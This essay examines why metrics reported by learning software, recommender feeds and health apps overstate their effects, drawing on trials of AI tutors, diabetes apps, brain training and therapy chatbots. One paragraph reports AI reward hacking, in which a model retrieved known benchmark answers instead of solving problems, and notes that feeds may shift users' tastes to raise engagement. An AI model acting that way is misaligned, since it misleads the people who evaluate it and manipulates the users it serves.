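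In the adversarial variant, someone whose aims differ from the company's learns what it counts and exploits that. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the perhaps apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, people who post in a feed can raise the company's reply count by drawing readers into quarrels. Suppose ending every post with a provocation raises the predicted chance of a reply from 1% to 3%. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply 27, the ratio in Twitter's 2023 code, that adds 0.02 × 27 = 0.54 to each post's score, as much as raising the chance of a like by 54 percentage points.

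Pupils who game a tutor's hints can also raise the reported figure without learning more, although they do it to finish the lesson and care little about the company's metrics. One sign of gaming is behavior that makes little sense except as a way to score, such as a run of right answers that each follow the last available hint. Better statistics won't help for long if people can adapt to them too.

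### When a system learns from its own choices

An adaptive system decides what users see and then learns from how they respond, so its data are partly a record of its own earlier decisions. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) use "algorithmic confounding" for the problems that arise when a platform treats these data as a plain record of what users like.

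One study simulated communities of 100 users, each of whom picked one item at a time from a ranked list. Users multiplied each item's appeal to them by a weight for its place in the list, then picked the item with the highest result. First place had a weight of 1 and tenth place about 0.16, which roughly matches how clicks fall off down a real list. Suppose a film with an appeal of 0.2 is in first place and one with an appeal of 1.0 is tenth. The results are 0.20 and 0.16, so the user picks the first film even though the other appeals to her five times as much. The system records a successful recommendation, and the next round of training makes similar films more likely to come first.

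When Chaney and colleagues retrained the simulated systems after every round, users' choices became more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, with no corresponding gain in how much users valued what they chose. Users whose choices converged most tended to get less value. With a single round of training, the extra similarity soon faded. The simulated users were simple, so the results show that the loop can do harm but not how much it does on any real platform.

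The same records can also mislead a company that is testing a replacement. Engineers often check a new algorithm by testing whether it would have predicted users' past choices. An algorithm that put the more appealing film first would fail that check, because the user picked the other one. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites evidence, from data in which users had seen randomly chosen items, that models trained or tested on the old system's data closely resembled the old system. So if accuracy on past records keeps improving while users who are shown a few random items choose them at least as often as before, the system may mainly be getting better at predicting its own influence.

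Tutoring programs can have a less obvious version of this problem. Once the software marks a pupil as having mastered fractions, it may stop setting fraction exercises. If the pupil then forgets how to do them, the software collects no wrong answers that could change that rating. A surprise review exercise some weeks later would reveal the error.

Chaney and colleagues assumed that people's tastes stay fixed, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies feeds that change what people want. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, for instance because there is more content for them, so a system trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to move users toward those tastes.

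Say a user engages with cooking videos at a rate of 0.6 and with political shouting at 0.2. After months of increasingly political recommendations, her rate for the shouting is 0.9, and that is most of what she sees. The company's engagement figure has risen from 0.6 to 0.9, which looks like a better match between user and content. But if her rate for the shouting would have stayed at 0.2 without the feed's influence, the same videos score only 0.2 by the tastes she would otherwise have had. Carroll and colleagues propose measuring this gap, here 0.7 per video, and penalizing systems that produce large ones. They approximate uninfluenced tastes with those that people would develop if they saw random recommendations.

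In their simulation, a system trained for long-term engagement drove users' tastes toward one spot. A system that looked only at the next choice did this too, but less. They acknowledge that their measure will sometimes penalize harmless systems, since people often come to enjoy things they wouldn't have found alone and are glad of it. They also note that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. A company could check by giving some users a less personalized feed for several months, then comparing what both groups search for on their own.

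AI developers face a closely related problem called reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as a model improving its measured score by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of achieving the intended result. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditor, itself an AI model, judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of deriving one. In reward hacking the trained model finds the loopholes, whereas in tutors and health apps mostly people do. A feed trained for long-term engagement could also exploit its measure by changing its users' tastes, without anyone at the company intending it.

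## Do gains inside learning software show up on outside tests?

Gains inside learning software usually show up on outside tests, but they are smaller there. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) analyzed 32 randomized trials of educational programs. The average effect was about 0.24 SD on tests that researchers wrote for the trial and 0.10 SD on tests that already existed.

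### Who wrote the test

A developer-made measure is a test or scale created by the people who built the program being evaluated. It can make the program look more effective than it is, even if nobody intends that, because people who write both lessons and tests tend to put the same things in each.

Suppose a vocabulary program teaches 100 of the 5,000 words that pupils of a certain age might meet, and raises the chance that a pupil knows each one from 40% to 60%. The company's test asks about 20 of the taught words, so the average score rises from 8 to 12. An outside test picks 20 words at random from all 5,000. On average, only 0.4 of those 20 are taught words, so the average score rises from 8 to 8.08. If one standard deviation is 4 points on both tests, the effect is 1 SD on the company's test and 0.02 SD on the outside test. Both results are correct, because the company's test measures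 how well pupils learned the list, while the outside test measures how much their vocabulary grew.

Real gaps are much smaller than this, but they appear consistently. *Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (Wolf and Harbatkin, 2023) used 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's collection of reviewed education research. Effects were larger on tests written by groups that might have had a stake in the program, and neither study quality nor how faithfully schools ran the programs explained the difference.

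Wolf and Harbatkin's most convincing comparison is within single studies, where the program, pupils and teachers are the same and only the test differs. Gilbert and Soland report that effects in this comparison were between 0.24 and 0.32 SD larger on tests written by the program's developer than on independent tests. A program with an effect of 0.10 SD on an independent test might therefore show an effect of about 0.34 to 0.42 SD on its developer's test. Wolf and Harbatkin conclude that the two kinds of test measure different things with only a little overlap. They question whether officials should choose programs based on developers' tests when they are ultimately responsible for results on independent ones.

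Gilbert and Soland looked at individual questions to try to explain the gap. If a program improves a general skill, pupils should gain about equally on every question that tests it, whereas if it mostly teaches particular content, the gains should be concentrated in a few questions. The effects on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.10 around the test's average on independent tests and 0.20 on researcher-made tests. One vocabulary test for first graders had an average effect of about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3 SD, even though the lessons reportedly didn't teach that word directly. In another trial, dropping a single question cut the measured effect by 40%.

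Allowing for this unevenness reduced the gap only from 0.14 SD to 0.12, or by about 15%, and the rest remains unexplained. Few of the 32 trials used both kinds of test, so Gilbert and Soland are mostly comparing different programs, and some of the gap may come from other differences between the studies. Their "researcher-made" category is also broader than "developer-made", since it includes tests by academics who aren't selling a product.

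Software for young children shows the same pattern. In *Measures Still Matter*, Gilbert, Young and Kim (2026) combined 141 studies of reading and mathematics apps for children aged 3 to 9. The average effect was 0.40 SD, which is large for education. Effects were bigger on researcher-made tests and on narrow skills that a child can finish learning, such as naming letters. They were smaller in randomized trials and in studies with more children. If a company quotes the 0.40, that average includes the kinds of study with the most favorable results.

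The true effects also vary widely around that average. Their standard deviation between studies is 0.37, so if they follow a bell curve, about one in seven is below zero. Neither an app's quality rating nor the amount of use predicted how well it did. More practice could still help within a given app, but comparisons between studies don't support the common claim that more minutes bring bigger gains.

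However, a broad outside test may miss what the program taught. Suppose a school uses a six-week program on fractions, and 3 of the 50 questions on the state exam involve fractions. If pupils go from getting half of those questions right to getting 80% right, the average exam score rises by 0.9 points. With a standard deviation of 9 points, that is an effect of 0.1 SD. A school that judged the program by the state exam alone could drop it even though it taught fractions well.

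This excuse is weak for i-Ready and similar programs, because both they and the state exam cover a whole year of reading or mathematics. For narrower programs, the best option is often a test of the same topic written by someone else. For example, a fractions test from another publisher covers what the pupils studied, but the program's builder had no chance to match the lessons to the questions.

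A meta-analysis, which pools the results of other studies, doesn't remove these problems if most of those studies share the same flaw. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 had positive findings, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

### Scores with the software's help and without it

Software collects most of its data while pupils have its help. In an exam they usually don't.

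In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practiced mathematics over several sessions, and each class was randomly assigned one of three kinds of help. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had the same model with hints from teachers and an instruction to guide pupils without giving away the answer. After each practice session, everyone took an exam with no help.

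| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbooks only | Exam score, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with teachers' hints | 127% higher | About the same |

From the practice scores alone, the maker of the second chatbot could have reported that its product more than doubled pupils' performance. On the exam, those pupils did no better than classmates who had used a textbook. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores but harmed learning, apparently because many pupils just asked it for the answers. A survey wouldn't have revealed the harm either, because its users didn't think they had learned less.

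This trial took place in one school, and the exams came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show what happens over a year. But other research has similar findings. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of 818 papers on AI in education, found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. AI tools improved performance on mathematics practice, programming and writing while students had access to them, but results were mixed when students worked without them. Tools that give step-by-step guidance did better than general-purpose chatbots.

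Only 14 of those 20 papers studied students' own use of AI. Half of the 14 were in universities and half in high schools outside the United States, and some of the studies lasted a single session of about 20 minutes. By November 2026, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence. Five of them studied pupils in American schools, where there had been no such studies in March, but the report warns against generalizing from these five to American schools as a whole. In *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, Meltzer (2026) reported on a new review that found some benefits for teachers but limited ones for students.

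An exam taken without AI seems to be the wrong test for some tasks, such as formatting a bibliography. Most adults now have AI available at work, much as they have calculators, and if a pupil will always have it too, her assisted score may matter more. This argument is less convincing for school mathematics, because later topics build on earlier ones, and someone who can't do the work alone will struggle to notice when the software gets it wrong. In either case, a company that reports assisted scores should label them as such.

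### When one product both teaches and tests

Amira is an AI tutor that listens to children reading aloud. New Mexico requires schools to use it three times a year to assess reading from kindergarten to second grade (roughly ages 5 to 8), according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026). Where a school also uses Amira for tutoring, the same company supplies both the lessons and the test that measures children's progress.

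When the same software tutors and tests a child, no lesson time goes to a separate test, and the tutor can start at once on the sounds the child finds hard. But an error in how the software hears or interprets the child could affect both the tutoring and the test. According to LA School Report, Wendy Graham, a parent and teacher in Las Cruces, found that when her daughter stumbled over the word "usually", Amira had her repeat it and spend time on its definition. Graham said her daughter knew what the word meant and just hadn't decoded it. If she's right, Amira misjudged the problem, and an assessment that relied on the same judgment would record the wrong weakness.

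Familiarity with the software could also raise scores. Children who practice with Amira every week get used to speaking clearly into a microphone and waiting for the avatar, so they might score higher on Amira's assessment than equally good readers who haven't had that practice. They would not have the same advantage when reading a printed passage to a teacher.

Another worry is model drift, a change in an AI system's behavior over time. Suppose the company updates its speech recognition in December, so that it wrongly marks 2 words in 100 as mistakes instead of 6. A class that reads as well in January as it did in September would appear to have improved. Willis (2026) reported in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* that 35 state legislators had asked for new safeguards and that the company disputed their concerns about drift and pupils' data. A school could check for drift by keeping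 some September recordings, if parents agree, and having the January version score them again.

Amira's chief executive, Mark Angel, defended its tutoring in a statement to The 74, saying that no other instructional program schools can use at scale has been studied by so many independent teams with such consistently positive results. His claim is relevant to whether Amira teaches children to read, but it doesn't address whether Amira's own assessment is a good way for a state to find out. The independent studies would be most useful on that question if they used other tests.

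There's no public evidence that Amira's scores are inflated, and much of the opposition has been about privacy. New Mexico now lets districts use a different assessment. Las Cruces switched off the recording feature, offered parents a paper test and said it would stop using Amira's tutoring. Willis (2026) reported in *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment's future* that the school board had also begun discussing how reliable the assessment is.

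Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) describes how independent researchers checked scores from LitLab, a similar reading tool, against human raters and a state literacy test. LitLab's scores for 200 recordings differed from the average of two human raters by 6.7%, while the raters differed from each other by 3.1%. The researchers also calculated each pupil's reading rate from LitLab's practice data and compared it with the pupil's state test score. The correlation was 0.52, which means that a child whose reading rate was one SD above average would typically score about half an SD above average on the state test.

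LitLab recognizes children's speech fairly accurately, but its practice data are only a moderate guide to their state test scores. The researchers had expected this because the practice texts are short and untimed. A high rate suggested that a child was reading well, but a low one could result from a soft voice or a noisy room. Accelerate advises schools to use a separate screening test to find struggling readers.

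### The 5 percent problem

An outside test doesn't help much if the published result leaves out most of the pupils. Khan Academy's 0.26 SD result came from MAP Growth, a widely used test from another organization, but it covered only the 4.7% of pupils who practiced as much as recommended.

Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of pupils use learning software as directed. The rest sit idly through the scheduled minutes in class or don't log in at home.

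The average gain of about 0.01 SD across all of Khan Academy's pupils assumes that the lighter users gained nothing. If they gained just 0.05 SD each, the average would be 0.06 SD, and about four fifths of the total benefit would have gone to pupils left out of the 0.26 SD figure. A district that buys the program for everyone therefore needs to know how much the lighter users gained, which the published figure doesn't measure. The 0.26 SD figure also compares pupils who chose to practice with pupils who didn't, so some of it probably reflects motivation.

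A low average isn't inevitable, though. *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments in which teachers received weekly coaching on using Khan Academy in mathematics lessons. The intention-to-treat effect was between 0.12 and 0.22 SD, at least ten times that 0.01.

The gains were concentrated in classes that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week. Practice time wasn't randomly assigned, so this may partly be because better-organized teachers get more practice out of their pupils and also teach better. The experiments also tested the software and the coaching together, so a school that buys Khan Academy without the coaching can't count on the same result.

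Cheaper ways of raising use have had much smaller effects. Duckworth, Ko and colleagues (2025) tested 15 sets of weekly emails, sent over four weeks to about 140,000 teachers whose pupils used Zearn, another mathematics program. Compared with simple reminders, the emails raised pupils' progress by 1.9% on average, so a class that would have finished 100 lessons finished about 102. The best set raised it by 5.1%, which Duckworth and colleagues adjusted down to 3.3% because the best of 15 results is probably due partly to luck.

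*A National Megastudy Shows That Email Nudges to Elementary School Teachers Boost Student Math Achievement* covered nearly 3 million pupils, enough to detect these small changes reliably. But it measured progress by lessons completed in Zearn, which is narrower than the "math achievement" in its title. Pupils who finish 2% more lessons have probably learned slightly more mathematics, but the difference would be very hard to detect on a state exam, and the study didn't check exam results.

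### What trials of AI tutors found in 2026

Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was released in 2023. It gives hints and asks questions, and is supposed to withhold answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with pupils who were behind in mathematics and had an extra remedial session each day. Randomly chosen pupils used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in those sessions, while the rest did their usual remedial work.

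Pupils assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD more over a school year than pupils who did the usual remedial work. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would produce a gain of up to 0.14 SD. Barshay (2026) notes in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the usual remedial work often included other programs, such as IXL and Zearn. The trial therefore compared Khan Academy with alternatives already in use, and the gain over no software could be larger.

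Khanmigo seems to have added little. The gains were similar to those in earlier studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, but the usage data support the same conclusion. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A company could easily publicize that 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but that figure doesn't show how often they used it.

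Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Barshay that the organization had already seen in its own data that students weren't engaging much with Khanmigo, and that the trial confirmed it. Internal metrics are often good evidence that people aren't using a product, but it takes an outside test to show whether the people who do use it are learning.

Khan also said that Khanmigo now appears automatically after a pupil gets a problem wrong, and that he plans to let a second attempt with its help count toward one of five correct answers. These changes may well get more pupils to use the tutor. But counting assisted attempts would make the five answers weaker evidence of what a pupil can do alone, for the same reason that hints do in knowledge tracing. If Khan Academy goes ahead, its mastery figures from before and after the change won't be comparable.

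*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a much worse result from a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 30 instructors either to add the university's AI study assistant to their courses or to teach as usual. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. It also lowered recorded participation in online course activities by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, but the statistical evidence was weaker (P < 0.10).

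Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the assistant caused this. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If it affected only the students who opened it, and that 15% also holds for the sections behind the main result, each user would have had to lose

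0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

That would drop an average student below the 1st percentile. A few questions to a chatbot couldn't plausibly do this, so either the assistant also affected students who never opened it, or most of the difference has another cause.

An instructor who has an AI assistant in the course might offer less help in person, or students might take its presence as permission to use ChatGPT for everything. Liu and colleagues say the results need to be read in light of the wider use of AI at the university. But the trial randomized only 15 instructors to each group, and the instructors set the final grades, so a few strict graders in one group could shift the result considerably. A common exam, marked by people who didn't know which sections had the assistant, would have been better evidence.

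The fall in participation is ambiguous too. Some of it was intended, since a student who asks the assistant for an essay's due date doesn't need to open the course page. But the recorded activities also included quizzes and assignment submissions, which a chatbot can't replace, so a large fall in those would be a concern. Participation is still a count of activity on a platform, which doesn't directly measure learning.

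Bartanen also objects to the word "tutor". Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students toward an answer. In the other courses it just answered questions. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The trial is decent evidence that giving students a chatbot with course materials doesn't help much, but very limited evidence about AI tutoring. The university built the assistant, so the builder's own study came out badly for its product.

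In the same month, Liu released a more encouraging study of Goblins, a mathematics practice site on which an AI tutor helps pupils by text, speech and drawings on a virtual whiteboard. About 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it during the 2025–26 school year, and their teachers chose the problems. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on an end-of-year standardized test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all, as Barshay reported in November.

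Half the pupils reached two problems a week, compared with the usual 5%. If Goblins caused the whole difference and did nothing for the other half, the average gain was about 0.055 SD, several times the figure for Khan Academy. But the share is high largely because the threshold is low. Only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more typical recommendation, so by that standard few pupils use it enough, as with other learning software. A low threshold is fine if two problems a week are enough to help, but this study can't establish that, because pupils who did the problems may have been keener to begin with.

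The Goblins and LitLab studies are part of a larger program. Accelerate, an American nonprofit, commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools covering roughly 21,000 pupils in 14 states. The companies agreed to the evaluations before seeing any results, and in Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Jason Godfrey, a managing director, promised a summary of every study, whether the findings are encouraging, disappointing or inconclusive. Without these commitments, we would mostly hear about the successes. Researchers compared pupils who used a tool with similar pupils who didn't, but none of the studies is a randomized trial.

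LitLab's result was more striking. Pupils in kindergarten to second grade whose teachers used it for about 14 weeks scored 0.38 SD higher than matched pupils in other classes on the Arkansas state literacy test, which neither LitLab nor the researchers wrote. Accelerate says that studies of reading technology find an average effect of about 0.16 SD, and pupils used LitLab for only about half the planned time. Such a large effect from so little use is a reason for suspicion, and the researchers wrote that the result "warrants scrutiny before it warrants confidence".

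One likely problem is the matching. The only reading score available from the fall classed each child as "ready" or "at risk". Two children in the same category could have very different reading skills, and if the stronger ones were more often in LitLab classes, they would have scored higher in spring anyway. The teachers all volunteered and the families opted in, which probably raises the estimate as well. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.60, so even before allowing for these problems, the data are compatible with an ordinary effect.

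The researchers also changed their outcome measure, which we know because their registered plan was public. They had planned to analyze scores on separate reading skills, but those skills differ between grades, so they sensibly switched to the overall score to combine the grades. On the original measures, all nine estimates were positive, but none was statistically significant after a correction for running nine tests. The samples were too small to detect small or moderate effects, so these results don't contradict the main result.

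Accelerate translates LitLab's 0.38 SD into two to three months of extra reading growth, and Goblins' 0.11 SD into about three months of extra mathematics growth. LitLab's effect is more than three times as large but converts to no more months because young children improve at reading very quickly. Middle schoolers' mathematics scores rise slowly relative to the spread between pupils, so a small effect equals many months. A school that used "months of learning" to choose between these two products would be comparing different units, even though the measure sounds easier to understand than standard deviations.

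## Do the improvements health apps report hold up in independent studies?

People who use health apps often improve. Independent studies usually find that similar people without the app improve too, so the app's effect is smaller than the improvement its maker reports, and sometimes too small to detect.

### Diabetes apps

HbA1c is the percentage of hemoglobin in a patient's blood that has sugar attached to it. It reflects average blood sugar over about three months, so eating carefully the day before a test makes little difference. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or more, and people above 9% run the highest risk of complications.

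Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024) assessed eight tools that connect to a finger-prick glucose meter and add reminders, advice or coaching. The institute reviewed 69 articles selected from published and company-submitted research, and ran no trials of its own. Only ten studies compared the change in HbA1c with the change under usual care, the treatment patients would normally get.

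The tools lowered HbA1c by 0.23 to 0.60 percentage points more than usual care did, excluding one small trial and one unusual diet program, both described below. Most of the results were under 0.5 points, which doctors commonly regard as the smallest difference that matters to a patient.

The companies' own figures were much larger. Some come from statements companies gave for Fierce Healthcare's article *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds*, and others come from studies the institute reviewed that had no comparison group.

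| Company | Reported fall in HbA1c among users | Fall beyond that of a comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Teladoc (Livongo) | 2.9 points in three months, for members starting at 9% or above | About 0.4 points at six months, which could be chance, and none by twelve |
| Perry Health | 2.9 points, for members starting at 9% or above | No qualifying study |
| Vida | 0.81 and 1.35 points in two studies | No qualifying study |
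| Omada | 0.8 points | No qualifying study |

Teladoc and Perry Health chose members with high starting levels, so regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the 2.9 points, and treatment accounts for more. The small trial enrolled 40 people who were starting insulin, with an average HbA1c of 10.8%. HbA1c fell by 3.2 points in the group with a digital tool and by 2.0 points in the group without one, so the fall without the tool was almost two thirds as large. The 1.2-point difference is still a large benefit, and the institute says these tools might help people who are new to insulin and start with high levels. But the evidence is weak, because the trial followed only 40 patients for about three months.

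The other exception is Virta, which coaches people through a diet so low in carbohydrates that the body burns fat for energy. After two years, its patients' HbA1c had fallen by 1.2 points more than under usual care, and many had levels below the diabetes threshold while taking no diabetes drug or only metformin. Patients chose whether to join, though, so Virta's group probably contained more people willing to follow a strict diet for two years. The institute supported wider use of Virta but considered the evidence for it less certain than the evidence for the other tools.

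The spending estimate is calculated from published averages. Treating a commercially insured American with type 2 diabetes costs about $17,335 a year, and each one-point drop in HbA1c is associated with a 1.7% lower bill, or about $295. A coaching app that lowers HbA1c by 0.37 points therefore saves about $109 a year, against an average price of $768. After allowing for the test strips and lancets that such programs include, the institute put the net cost at $484 per user per year.

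On those assumptions, an app would have to lower HbA1c by about 2 points more than usual care to pay for itself within a year. High doses of the standard drugs achieve only 1.0 to 1.2 points. Rami Bailony, who runs the clinic company Enara Health, complained that insurers pay premium prices for drugs with mild to moderate benefits but expect services to both improve health and save money. His objection to the spending test is fair, but it doesn't apply to the clinical results, where most of the tools missed a threshold that the drugs easily meet.

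The companies had other objections. Omada's chief medical officer told Fierce Healthcare that only 30% of its members join with a raised HbA1c, and that the rest want to lose weight or control their blood pressure. People whose HbA1c is already healthy can't lower it much, so this is a good reason to look at other outcomes. The Peterson Health Technology Institute also looked at weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, and found no meaningful gains from any of the tools except Virta's. DarioHealth's chief medical officer said the review had left out relevant experts and studies. An industry group pointed out that the institute had no endocrinologists among its clinical advisers and had modeled savings instead of using insurers' actual bills. Teladoc said its program for chronic conditions returned 3.4 times its cost, a figure calculated with a method that the actuarial firm Milliman had reviewed.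 According to the institute, such company estimates typically omit the price of the product and count savings that patients would have achieved anyway.

The companies could have objected more strongly that little of the evidence concerned their own products. Six of the ten comparisons tested similar tools made by others. The institute assumed that Perry Health, Verily's Onduo and Vida, which had no qualifying studies, perform like the rest of their category. That is a reasonable guess for a buyer with no better evidence, but nobody has tested it. Still, these companies had raised between $26 million and $500 million each and could have paid for a trial.

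The institute posted a new version of the report in July 2026, but the only change it lists is that the executive summary is now part of the main document. The evidence is unchanged from March 2024. The review excluded continuous glucose monitors, which companies were already adding by then, so it may underrate what those companies sell now.

### Brain training

Lumosity, a set of some 40 online games made by Lumos Labs, mainly measured how well people played those games, whereas a diabetes app at least reports a blood test result. Users' scores rose with practice, but the advertising claimed that playing for 10 to 15 minutes three or four times a week would also improve performance at work and school and protect against memory loss and dementia.

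In January 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, charged Lumos Labs with deceiving customers by making advertising claims about its games that it lacked the evidence to support. The company agreed to pay $2 million of a $50 million judgment, and the commission suspended the rest because the company couldn't afford it. The company also had to have sound scientific evidence before making such claims again. It is easier to show that a company lacked evidence for its claims than to show that its games don't work.

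Whether brain-training apps work depends on transfer, the improvement of abilities that a person hasn't practiced. In *Putting brain training to the test*, Owen and colleagues (2010) reported a six-week online study of 11,430 people. Those who trained on exercises made for the study improved on every task they practiced, but on other tests of memory and reasoning they gained no more than a control group that looked up answers to obscure questions.

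Lumos Labs ran its own large randomized trial, which compared ten weeks of Lumosity with ten weeks of online crosswords (Hardy et al., 2015, *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training*). Among the 4,715 people analyzed, the Lumosity group gained about 0.25 SD more on a set of cognitive tests. Crosswords are a decent comparison because they also occupy the mind and people expect them to help. But the company supplied the tests, which were short computer tasks similar to its games, and about half of the people assigned to a group didn't finish.

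Kable and colleagues (2017) found nothing similar when they tested Lumosity at the University of Pennsylvania, in *No Effect of Commercial Cognitive Training on Brain Activity, Choice Behavior, or Cognitive Performance*. For ten weeks, 128 young adults played either Lumosity or ordinary video games. The Lumosity players got better at Lumosity, but on standard cognitive tests they improved only as much as the video game players and a third group that took the tests twice without playing anything. A trial of this size could miss an effect as small as 0.25 SD, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Neither trial measured practical outcomes, such as whether people forgot fewer appointments.

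One other exercise has a better record. The American ACTIVE trial trained older adults to spot objects quickly on a screen, and its 20-year follow-up, published in 2026, used insurance records to count dementia diagnoses. The risk was about a quarter lower among people who also received booster sessions, but not among those who had only the original training. Only participants who had completed most of the first sessions could get boosters, so some self-selection remains. Still, dementia diagnoses matter to users, and the exercise's makers don't control the insurance records. The result can't be credited to Lumosity, because the trial tested a different exercise.

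### Mental-health chatbots

Depression has no blood test, so studies of mental-health chatbots rely on people's reports of their own symptoms. Some also lack a comparison group. In one such study, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two of them at Slingshot AI, followed 305 adults who used the company's chatbot over one summer. A study like this can show whether people will use a product, but their symptoms could improve for any of the reasons that inflate an app's own progress metrics.

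A 2025 trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, with 210 American adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it unprompted for four more. Very few people dropped out.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after eight weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list. People on the waiting list therefore had more than half the improvement of those who used the chatbot. The 3.7-point difference is still substantial, at about 0.6 SD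 of the changes in score.

The Dartmouth laboratory that built Therabot also ran the trial, with funding from the college. It used standard published questionnaires, which limits how much a developer can influence the scoring. But the participants filled them in themselves and knew whether they had the app, so hope and gratitude could have affected their answers. People on a waiting list may also put off doing anything else about their depression because they expect help soon. In MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network objected to the developer's role and to a control group that did nothing. Psychotherapists have their own interest in the matter, but the Dartmouth center where the team works also wants a tougher comparison next time.

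The trial tested Therabot with human supervision. Staff read the chatbot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. A company that sold the same chatbot to a million people without those staff would be selling a different product from the one tested.

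Limbic, a London company, tested its therapy app against an active control, a comparison group that gets another plausible form of help so that both groups spend time on their problems and expect to feel better. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company randomly gave 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores either the app or a digital workbook. Both covered the same exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression improved by about the same amount in both groups.

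Limbic had predicted that the app would also reduce symptoms more than the other product, and its employees published the result anyway. If the company had reported only its engagement figures, a buyer would have had good reason to expect better outcomes. McFadyen and colleagues also found that people who chose the app's guided sessions improved more in anxiety and well-being. But those people selected themselves, like the pupils who complete their recommended minutes, and the team treats the finding as something to test in further research. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either product helped.

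In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. After three weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen 2.7 points more in the ChatMind group and 2.5 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the group that only completed questionnaires. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale.

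ChatMind's lead over ChatGPT on the PHQ-9 was therefore 0.2 points. With so few participants, more than a third of whom were missing from the final survey, the true difference could be more than 2 points in either direction. The trial doesn't prove that a specialized chatbot adds nothing. But if ChatMind's maker had compared it only with doing nothing, the result would have looked like evidence for ChatMind's method of therapy, even though talking to any chatbot may have been enough.

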